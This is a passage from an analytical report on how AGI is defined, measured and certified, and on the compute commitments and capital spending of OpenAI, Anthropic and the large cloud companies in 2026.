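| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
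| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Just over half of the 43 points GPT-5 missed were for the three kinds of memory. It scored zero on storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

A system could score 90% without being able to remember anything from the day before. The total of 57% is therefore easy to misread as a measure of progress, like Chen's estimate that OpenAI has covered 80% of the distance to AGI. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months apart, reaches 100% in early 2029, but the score for storage did not change between the two models.

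Hendrycks and colleagues also chose the equal weights, to favor breadth. As a result, speed, which includes reaction time and moving a mouse pointer, counts as much as reasoning. Majumdar objects more generally to definitions based on high scores across many tasks, because an average over a chosen set of tests describes performance on those tests, not generality itself. Before the Hendrycks paper came out, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had criticized AI researchers for claiming to measure intelligence when psychologists still disagree about what it is.

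A theory based on human test results may also fit machines badly. Nearly everyone who can do calculus can remember yesterday's conversation, so a psychologist testing people's mathematics doesn't need to test their memory. GPT-5, however, got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage. This gap is a reason to doubt that human categories describe machines well, but it is also the best argument for testing each ability separately.

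These scores cannot show whether Astra is AGI, because they are for older models. Anyone assessing Astra would have to decide whether notes count as memory, and the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ on the same issue. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes through a long task and search earlier parts of it. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its parameters or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities so that workarounds do not hide a weakness. A practical compromise would be to test whether Astra can use its notes to do everything memory would allow, such as applying a correction unprompted weeks later.

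### Whether AGI is a useful milestone

Gary Marcus is one of the authors of *A Definition of AGI*, so at least one prominent critic of claims about AGI accepts that it can be defined. His objection is that companies claim generality on the basis of impressive but uneven results. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet on five tests. An AI would have to:

- follow a film and explain the characters' motives
- do the same for a novel
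- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check

Marcus would lose if AI passed three of the tests by 2029, but he argued that passing only one or two would not show generality. The last test looks the most achievable because AI already writes some proofs in checkable form. The kitchen test is probably the hardest because it needs a capable robot, which many definitions of AGI do not require.

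On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025, Satya Nadella dismissed companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He argued that if AI is comparable to the Industrial Revolution, economies should grow accordingly, and he proposed 10% growth as the test. A company would find it much harder to manipulate world GDP than a test score. But growth can lag behind technology for years, so by this test a machine that could do every job would not count as AGI until employers had reorganized around it. His view also suited Microsoft, which still had a lot to lose from a declaration that AGI had arrived.

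The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. They expect no comparable moment for AI, because its economic effects depend on companies learning to use it, which takes decades. Businesses and governments would therefore have nothing in particular to do in response to a declaration of AGI. The response to Brockman's announcement is consistent with their argument.

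One reply is that if a system could do AI research by itself, its developer could use it the same day, and AI progress might speed up long before hospitals or law firms changed. This is a serious objection to the idea that no threshold matters, but it gives weaker support to AGI as the threshold, since an automated AI researcher might be useless at most other work. Governments would do better to watch for the ability to automate AI research, much as OpenAI watches for dangerous hacking skills.

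Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AGI is also a bad goal for researchers. When a goal is vague, scientists can later interpret almost any result as progress toward it. They warn of "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider group of people.

They respond to the suggestion that researchers should simply define AGI better by accepting that papers such as *Levels of AGI* have solved some of the problems. But they argue that a single goal for the whole field still conflicts with having many specific ones, and that no definition can remove the hopes and fears people attach to the word. Brockman, for example, used the word without committing himself to any of the available definitions.

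Their advice is sound for choosing a research project but less helpful for judging what a company says. OpenAI will not drop its mission because academics dislike the term "AGI", and without agreed definitions outsiders would have even less to test its claims against.

### Who could certify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft have dropped AGI as a condition for payments, and Musk's lawsuit ended before any court had to define it. Neither the US government's review of models nor the European Commission's is designed to decide whether a model is AGI. Brockman told reporters that the US government had examined Astra and asked for no changes. Constantin notes that this review is voluntary and explicitly does not amount to approval, while the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

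Majumdar argues that no computable procedure can completely certify AGI. His proof draws on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property. People can still test one system on a sample of tasks and state how confident they are in the result. If a system passed all of 300 randomly chosen tasks, testers could be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of such tasks.

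It is harder to agree on the tasks and on who grades them. ARC Prize could test any company's model, but it has refused to treat its own games as proof of AGI. DeepMind's cognitive profiles still lack good tests for several faculties. The LEAP panel may be the closest thing to an independent judge, since its members could vote on whether AGI, as their survey defines it, exists. Such a vote would have no legal force and might come years late, but no single company would control it.

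OpenAI could make its case easier to judge now by having outside graders compare Astra with professionals on GDPval. It could then apply the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues describe and publish the results for each ability, including long-term memory.

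## What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spend

OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases worth about $901 billion, which run until 2045. The totals measure different things, because OpenAI's is a forecast and Anthropic's is what it has already agreed to pay.

### How a lab pays for computing it cannot yet afford

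A lab has to reserve computing power long before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Labs combine several ways of paying:

| Method | How it works | Can the lab cut it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Investors buy shares | Nothing to repay, but earlier owners hold a smaller part of the company |
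| Debt | The lab borrows and pays interest | No |
| Lease | Another company buys the chips or builds the data center and rents it to the lab | Usually not before the lease ends |
| Purchase contract with a minimum | The lab promises a cloud company a fixed sum over several years | No, it pays even for capacity it does not use |
| Option or cancellable contract | The lab may take capacity up to a ceiling | Yes, sometimes after a notice period |
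| Supplier investment | A supplier buys shares in the lab or lends to it, and the lab buys the supplier's products | The purchases often bind the lab |

Anthropic's contract with Google commits Anthropic to a minimum level of spending. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic's draft prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

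Leases bring in money from lenders who have no other connection to AI. In a $63 billion deal announced on October 26, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the difference between 72.5% of the amount still owed and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the lenders up to $29 billion, and they would lose the other $11 billion. The chips are Google-designed TPUs, which fewer companies can use than Nvidia's chips, so they might be hard to lease to anyone else.

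Anthropic can also cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is normally 9%. If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes become convertible at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of notes could be exchanged for shares worth about $1.18 billion.

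Suppliers often invest in the labs they sell to. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, while Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Those investments could pay for at most half of the order. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Nvidia is also helping OpenAI by "essentially backstopping massive debt vehicles" for its data centers in return for chip orders.

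Even if a lab cannot cancel a contract, it may be unable to pay what it owes. If a lab ran out of money, its suppliers might accept less than they were owed rather than lose one of their largest customers.

### OpenAI's changing totals

OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025 as a plan to build $500 billion worth of data centers with 10 gigawatts of capacity. According to CNA, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment fund MGX are expected to share the cost. OpenAI's own spending could therefore be much less than $500 billion at first, then grow as it pays its partners to use the data centers.

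In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. These included an October contract to buy another $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft. The figure combined such contracts with deals that OpenAI could still reduce.

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put the cost at $856 billion. The first figure covered compute and the second "computing power and infrastructure", so some of the increase may come from counting more kinds of spending (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

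| Date | Figure | Average per year | What it measures | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 2025 | $500 billion | Not comparable | Cost of building Stargate, shared among partners | Company statement |
| Oct. 2025 | $250 billion | Period not given | Azure services from Microsoft | Contract |
| Nov. 2025 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years | $175 billion | Long-term commitments of all kinds | Company statement |
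| Feb. 2026 | About $600 billion by 2030 | $120 billion | Compute | Company statement |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion through 2030 | $150 billion | Compute | Press report |
| July 2026, reported in Sept. | About $856 billion through 2030 | $171 billion | Computing power and infrastructure | Company presentation seen by the Financial Times |

The February reduction did not last. OpenAI's yearly average is now $171 billion, almost back to the average implied by the $1.4 trillion. The last two figures date from the same month, so they may differ in scope rather than reflect a new increase between July and September.

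### OpenAI's revenue and cash

The same presentation forecasts revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, with a total of $840 billion over the five years, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) adds $262 billion of other spending. The projected cash burn follows from these numbers:

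$856 billion + $262 billion − $840 billion = $278 billion

In May OpenAI had projected a cash burn of $305 billion. Stan explains that spending can rise while the burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. A higher revenue forecast would have the same effect, and the published figures do not show which mattered more. The revenue forecast is ambitious. If revenue grew from $36 billion to $350 billion at a constant rate, it would rise 77% a year and total about $760 billion, so to reach $840 billion OpenAI must expect its fastest growth in the earlier years.

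Reports differ on OpenAI's current revenue. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual run rate near $70 billion at the end of September. A source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion and projected $70 billion for the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The quarterly results fit the lower figure better. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that revenue rose by about half between the second and third quarters, to $10 billion. If revenue grew steadily each month at that pace, the run rate would have been about $45 billion in September and $52 billion in October, and would reach $68 billion in December. Axios's sources may have been describing the year-end projection.

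An average of $171 billion a year is more than three times what OpenAI now earns, or about two and a half times if the run rate is $70 billion. The spending will also vary from year to year. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so its costs, excluding employees' stock, were about $21 billion. At that rate it would spend about $84 billion a year in total. If computing and infrastructure take $80 billion in 2026, which is probably too high, the other four years would have to average $194 billion.

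OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and the Financial Times reported that it was on course to use up that money by 2028. In November it raised another $15 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Asianet Newsable), citing CNBC, says it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. After both rounds, OpenAI would still need about $141 billion to cover its projected cash burn by 2030, less whatever cash it held before March. It filed confidentially to go public in June, but Altman said in September that it would not do so in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders cannot tell how much of its spending plan is binding.

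### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's contracts are much easier to examine because it published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Tom's Hardware lists the contracts that the prospectus describes. In the table, "no" allows for exceptions, such as a supplier breaking the contract.

| Partner | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | No |
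| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | No |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, including Amazon's own chips | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | No |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips through Azure | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | No |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | No, but it pays only for what Nscale delivers |
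| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a building |
| AMD | AMD chips | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Not stated | No, but the amount is not fixed |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | More TPUs | $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivered 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

The SpaceX contract's $120.5 billion maximum can mislead, because Anthropic could cancel early and pay far less. Anthropic expects to reach full capacity in December 2026 and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month. The periods in which it cannot cancel end in January and March 2027. If it gave notice in March, it would pay for December to June, or about $22 billion. SpaceX can also cancel, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out. Musk, who controls SpaceX, sells a rival to Claude and publicly called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February, so Anthropic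 has some reason not to depend on those chips.

Press reports have given several totals for Anthropic's commitments. The draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September showed commitments to six partners totaling at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. In the October version, the total for the same six partners was about $571 billion, because Anthropic had expanded its deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google. MarketWatch also counted later partners and estimated TPU purchases, for a total of up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that this total mixes minimums, ceilings and estimates.

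Anthropic put its own total at $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10, in amendments to its prospectus. Anthropic's total is the best one to use because the company could face lawsuits if it misled investors. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of capacity without fixed dollar commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That is about the combined value of the AMD deal and the later TPUs. Without those two, the contracts in the table add up to about $637 billion, so more than $260 billion of the November 10 total must come from commitments not in the table.

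Long leases on data centers are one likely source. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and place them in buildings that other companies own, power and operate, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Such buildings have to stay useful much longer than chips do. capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites the accounts of the data-center company TeraWulf, which show a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky.

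Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year, which leaves about $30 billion a year until 2045. Anthropic will almost certainly add to these amounts by signing more contracts.

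### How Anthropic plans to pay

Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion in a month, according to its filing, as cited in HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. That is more than the $70.7 billion due over the year, but Anthropic also has to pay its staff, sales partners and other bills. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. It spent 58% of that on computing, and its operating margin was −3%.

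The reported net loss was far larger, at $104 billion for nine months, but $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, these became worth more to the investors who held them. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss for Anthropic, even though the company did not spend the money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter.

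Investors have been much more willing to finance Anthropic since its revenue took off. Fortune (2026) reported that it raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, then $65 billion in May at nearly $1 trillion. On November 18 it priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. The sale totaled $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. A private placement added $26 billion from companies including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom, all of which also supply its computing.

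The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that the offering left Anthropic with about $230 billion in cash and was probably the company's last equity sale for the foreseeable future. Anthropic would then have to fund further growth from revenue and debt. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, rating agencies put its bonds one notch below investment grade, so lenders still see a real risk of default.

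### Powerful AI in the prospectus

Anthropic told potential investors that "Powerful AI" will be able to "exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", according to the draft described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. This is somewhat broader than Amodei's 2024 definition, which required superiority only in most relevant fields, but the two are otherwise close.

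thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop, meaning to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, Anthropic is asking shareholders to rely on the event that Jack Clark gave a 60% chance by the end of 2028. The company also lists it as a danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites its warnings that one model could pass its flaws on to the next, and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them.

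The market estimate in the prospectus is more modest than these passages. Anthropic cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative effect on the world economy will reach $22.5 trillion through 2031, and says this is probably too low. Over five years, the forecast would average $4.5 trillion a year, or about 4% of last year's world GDP. A system that outperformed people at most paid work should have a much larger effect, so IDC probably assumed AI well short of AGI.

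### What happens if the dates are wrong

OpenAI could meet its revenue forecast without AGI, but only if AI did far more paid work than it does now. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users out of nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. At $20 a month, it would take 1.46 billion subscribers to bring in $350 billion a year. That is more than everyone who uses ChatGPT now, so much of the money would have to come from businesses. American workers in the 44 occupations GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year, so $350 billion is about 12% of their pay. A very good assistant might bring in that much worldwide even if it couldn't replace most of the people who use it.

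A delay would be more dangerous than a stricter definition of AGI. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $36 billion in 2027 and then followed the forecast a year late, its five-year revenue would fall from $840 billion to $526 billion. If it did not cut its spending, its cash burn would rise from $278 billion to $592 billion. A one-year error is not unusual in this industry, and Altman's forecast of when agents would join the workforce was probably off by about that much.

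Anthropic's existing commitments are easier to meet. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and its costs other than computing stayed at their third-quarter level, by the end of 2030 it would have taken in about $344 billion and paid about $450 billion for computing and $130 billion for everything else. The shortfall of roughly $235 billion is almost exactly the cash it has. This calculation is rough, and it compares what Anthropic has signed with everything OpenAI plans to buy. But it suggests that Anthropic could honor its contracts until the end of 2030 even if powerful AI did not appear by then, provided that it signed few new ones and competitors did not take its customers.

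Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a company would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing for $1 trillion of annual revenue and then earned $800 billion. He therefore plans for slower growth than he thinks possible and buys less computing than his own forecasts would justify. This makes the contracts weak evidence of when he expects powerful AI. A company that expected only better coding tools and many more customers might have signed most of them too.

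These commitments do affect how easily Anthropic can slow down. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, in a post quoted in Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The payments due in the year to September 2027 come to nearly $1.4 billion a week, and most of the large contracts require them whether or not Anthropic trains anything. In the first half of 2026, however, at least 66% of its computing went to training, research and internal use, while customers wanted more of Claude than the company could supply. During a pause in training, Anthropic could use much of that capacity to serve them. This would bring in revenue at once, but Anthropic would be left with older models if its competitors carried on training.

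## What the large technology companies are spending, and how much of it is for AGI

Much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy is in data centers that larger companies are building. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (capex), meaning long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Probably only a minority of this is for AGI, because the companies also use the same data centers to run office software, choose advertisements and serve paying customers.

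### What the four companies have reported

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025 and has raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). In July, Alphabet raised its plan from around $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Microsoft's forecast fell from $175 billion in July to about $170 billion in October.

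The table gives the latest results. Free cash flow is roughly the cash a business generates minus its capex.

| Company | Capex, July to Sept. 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | About $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months | Significant increase in 2027 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the quarter | Significant increase in 2027 |
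| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | $18.6 billion in the quarter | Over $50 billion in Oct. to Dec. 2026 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion in the quarter | "Investing aggressively" after 2026 |

In those three months the four companies spent $207 billion, about half of what they spent in all of 2025. Alphabet and Amazon did not give a spending figure for 2027, and Meta was still drawing up its budget (Meta, 2026). *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) quotes an investor who said that a figure of $300 billion from Alphabet could "scare the market".

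Microsoft spent less than it had forecast because suppliers delivered some capacity late, not because it changed its plans, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Amazon raised its planned spending partly because memory chips were in short supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026). Microsoft's finance chief also mentioned higher memory and storage costs. Some of the growth in capital spending therefore pays for higher prices rather than more computing power.

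Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is renting a lot of computing power to a competitor, even though Musk predicts superhuman AI by 2027. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year to use Nvidia chips if neither side cancels. xAI could have used those chips to train its own model, Grok.

In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Eddie Wu said in September that it would spend more. The original plan averages about $18 billion a year, or 8% of what Amazon expects to spend in 2026. Wu also said in February 2025 that AGI was the main objective of Alibaba's AI work, but Alibaba also rents this infrastructure to customers.

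### What executives say the money buys

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talks mostly about customer demand. He said Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up". Most of the $220 billion is for Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, though the total also includes robots and satellites. AWS has a revenue run rate of $184 billion, and Jassy expects it to pass $1 trillion within five to ten years. That would take annual growth of 40% over five years or 18% over ten. He has forecast growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would put AWS on the five-year path. He did not say that this growth depended on AGI.

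Cloud companies can also point to their backlogs, the value of contracts that customers have signed but not yet used. Amazon's is $578 billion and Google Cloud's is $561 billion. Microsoft's, which also covers software, is $677 billion, according to ANI's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026).

However, some of those customers are AI labs. OpenAI's October 2025 contract with Microsoft and Anthropic's later one total about $295 billion, which would be 44% of Microsoft's backlog if the labs had not yet used any of the computing they had contracted for. On the same assumption, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google would be about a fifth of Google Cloud's backlog. Cloud demand therefore includes two labs' large bets on their own future, as well as orders from banks and retailers.

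Meta is not mainly a cloud company, so it cannot explain its spending as cloud companies do. It says AI already substantially increases its advertising revenue by improving recommendations and engagement, but it expects its superintelligence lab to take longer to earn a return. Meta divides its computing among model training, its core business and new products, and has not published how much goes to each.

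Google CEO Sundar Pichai told Alex Kantrowitz that Google DeepMind's most advanced research gets computing power first, which can limit what Google Cloud sells in the short term (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). This is better evidence of spending on AGI than a mission statement, because Google is giving up revenue for the research. But better models also improve Google's existing products, so the company would have a reason to prioritize the research even if it didn't expect AGI until 2050.

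### Research and serving users

Labs use computing power to develop models and to serve users. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research money paid for experiments rather than the final training of released models. Anthropic devotes a similar share, at least 66%, to research and internal work.

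These proportions are probably much lower at a cloud company, because most of its customers want to run existing models. They also change with demand. If a lab doubled its computing and gave all the new capacity to paying users, research would fall from 66% of the total to 33%, even if the lab ran just as many experiments.

### Why the announcements can't be added together

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab uses the money to pay for a $10 billion contract with a cloud company, which spends the same $10 billion on chips from the chip maker. The three companies announce an investment, a cloud contract and a chip order totaling $30 billion.

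The same $10 billion has passed through all three companies and returned to the chip maker. The cloud company has new chips, the lab has the right to use them, and the chip maker has shares in the lab. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker has in effect spent $3 billion to get $10 billion worth of shares. A total for data-center investment should include the $10 billion chip purchase and leave out the other two announcements.

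Real deals are more complicated, because the cloud company has to pay for electricity and buy the chips before the lab has paid for several years of using them. Alphabet's dealings with Anthropic are an example. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $56 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, and the stakes were mainly Anthropic shares, according to Mint's *Alphabet swaps buybacks for data centers. Wall Street is getting nervous* (2026). Alphabet is also building data centers partly to fulfill Anthropic's contract with Google Cloud. Adding the shares, the contract and the data centers together would count some of the same money more than once.

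Investments can also make reported profits look better. Amazon (2026) recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on its investments in Anthropic, which was also one of its cloud customers.

The capex of the four large companies can be added together fairly safely, because each is mostly buying its own equipment. Adding Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments to that total would double-count some spending, because much of that money will pay to use the same equipment.

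### Upper and lower bounds

How much of the $730 billion is for AGI depends on the definition. The estimates below count spending on research and training to make general-purpose models more capable, and assume that the 2026 plans hold. A narrower definition would count only the spending that companies would stop if they became certain that AGI was impossible. That amount could be close to zero, because better models might still be profitable.

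| Estimate | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling | All capex at the four companies, at the top of their plans | $740 billion |
| Generous upper bound | They use all of it as Anthropic uses its computing, 66% for research and internal work | About $490 billion |
| Middle estimate | Research by OpenAI and Anthropic, plus a third of Meta's capex | About $160 billion |
| Lower bound | Research costs at Alphabet and Anthropic only | About $41 billion |

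Alphabet reported a third-quarter operating loss of $7.66 billion on activities it does not assign to any one business, and said this was primarily AI research and development, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). That is $30.6 billion at an annual rate, but "primarily" may mean little more than half, so the lower bound includes only $15 billion of it. The lower bound also includes about $26 billion a year for Anthropic, which spent about $10 billion on computing in the same quarter, counting 66% of that as research and internal use. Both figures are running costs, including some salaries at Alphabet, so they are only a rough substitute for capex. The lower bound is much too low as a best guess because it counts nothing for OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

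The middle estimate uses the backlogs of the cloud companies Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Anthropic's contracts with all three, plus OpenAI's with Microsoft, make up about 29% of the combined backlog. If the three companies spend 29% of their capex to serve these labs, and the labs use 66% of that for research, about $111 billion of that capex goes to research. Adding a third of Meta's planned capex, on the arbitrary assumption that its three uses get equal shares, brings the total to about $158 billion, or 22% of the four companies' capex.

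This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Some of the lab contracts are already partly used, which would lower it. It omits Google DeepMind's own research and OpenAI's contracts with other cloud companies, which would raise it. But AGI research would account for most of the money only under quite extreme assumptions.

### Whether the spending shows belief

Enthusiasts often cite capital spending as proof that company leaders sincerely expect AGI soon, arguing that nobody spends hundreds of billions of dollars on something they don't believe in. Alphabet has made financial sacrifices for its capital spending. It had negative free cash flow in the second quarter for the first time in 22 years as a public company, then again in the third. It bought back no shares in the first half of the year and sold new ones instead. According to EconoTimes, Pichai said Google plans its infrastructure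 two to three years ahead, so its current orders partly reflect what it expects in 2028 and 2029.

But Google could be expecting ordinary demand in those years. Pichai himself has put AGI slightly after 2030. Satya Nadella is skeptical of AGI milestones, yet Microsoft is spending nearly as much as Alphabet, so a company's spending is weak evidence of whether its chief executive is a skeptic or a believer.

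Jassy's forecast for the AI market also fits poorly with belief in an imminent takeoff. He expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist in two to three years, with most companies using several of them, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. That would be late 2028 or 2029, when Demis Hassabis expects AGI. Someone who thought one lab would soon automate its research and leave the others behind would probably not expect several labs to have comparable models then. Oracle, another large cloud company, expects its capex to peak in this fiscal year and the next.

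Fear of falling behind can also explain a lot of the spending. Cai and Sriram report that investors worry both that companies will spend too much and that they will fall behind by spending too little. Google has a particular reason to fear falling behind. Its chief business officer said that search advertising had slowed more than expected because people were using AI Mode, a chatbot version of search that still carries few ads. Google is expanding AI Mode anyway, probably because it would rather lose some advertising revenue to its own chatbot than lose users to ChatGPT.

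Even a company that thinks early AGI is unlikely may have good reason to prepare for it. Suppose it is considering $100 billion of extra data centers. If AGI arrives soon, having them will be worth $1 trillion to the company in profit. If it doesn't, the company can rent them out and will lose only $50 billion. With p as the chance of early AGI, building is worthwhile on average when

p × $1,000 billion > (1 − p) × $50 billion

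which is true for any p above about 5%. The amounts are invented, but they show why heavy spending is compatible with thinking that AGI will probably come late. If ordinary demand were strong enough to cover the cost, the company would build even with p at zero.

How a company uses its computing reveals more about its priorities than how much it buys. Google keeps scarce chips for research when customers would pay for them, which suggests that its leaders highly value future models. SpaceX rents chips to competitors, which suggests that immediate income matters more to it or that it has more chips than it can use.

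### If AGI comes late

Chips lose value much faster than buildings. About 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes to short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). At that rate, about $128 billion of Microsoft's $170 billion for 2026 would go to short-lived assets and $42 billion to longer-lived ones.

If the equipment lost value evenly over five years, it would be worth $51 billion after three years and nothing after five. A company that bought chips in 2026 for an AGI it expected in 2028 would have to replace nearly all of them if AGI arrived in 2032, though it would still have the buildings and their power connections. Microsoft's shift toward chips therefore makes its spending easier to adjust, because it can stop replacing them if demand is lower than expected, but leaves it less time to earn the money back.

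Alphabet has less freedom to wait. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031. That is more than five times its planned capex for 2026. Some will fall due regardless of when AGI arrives.

If AGI came later than expected, the data centers would still be used as long as businesses kept buying cloud services and better coding tools. The danger is that the large labs might all need less computing at once. Google could then lose payments from Anthropic, and its Anthropic shares could fall in value. It would also have to find other users for chips it had built partly for Anthropic, while Amazon and Microsoft were trying to fill empty capacity too.

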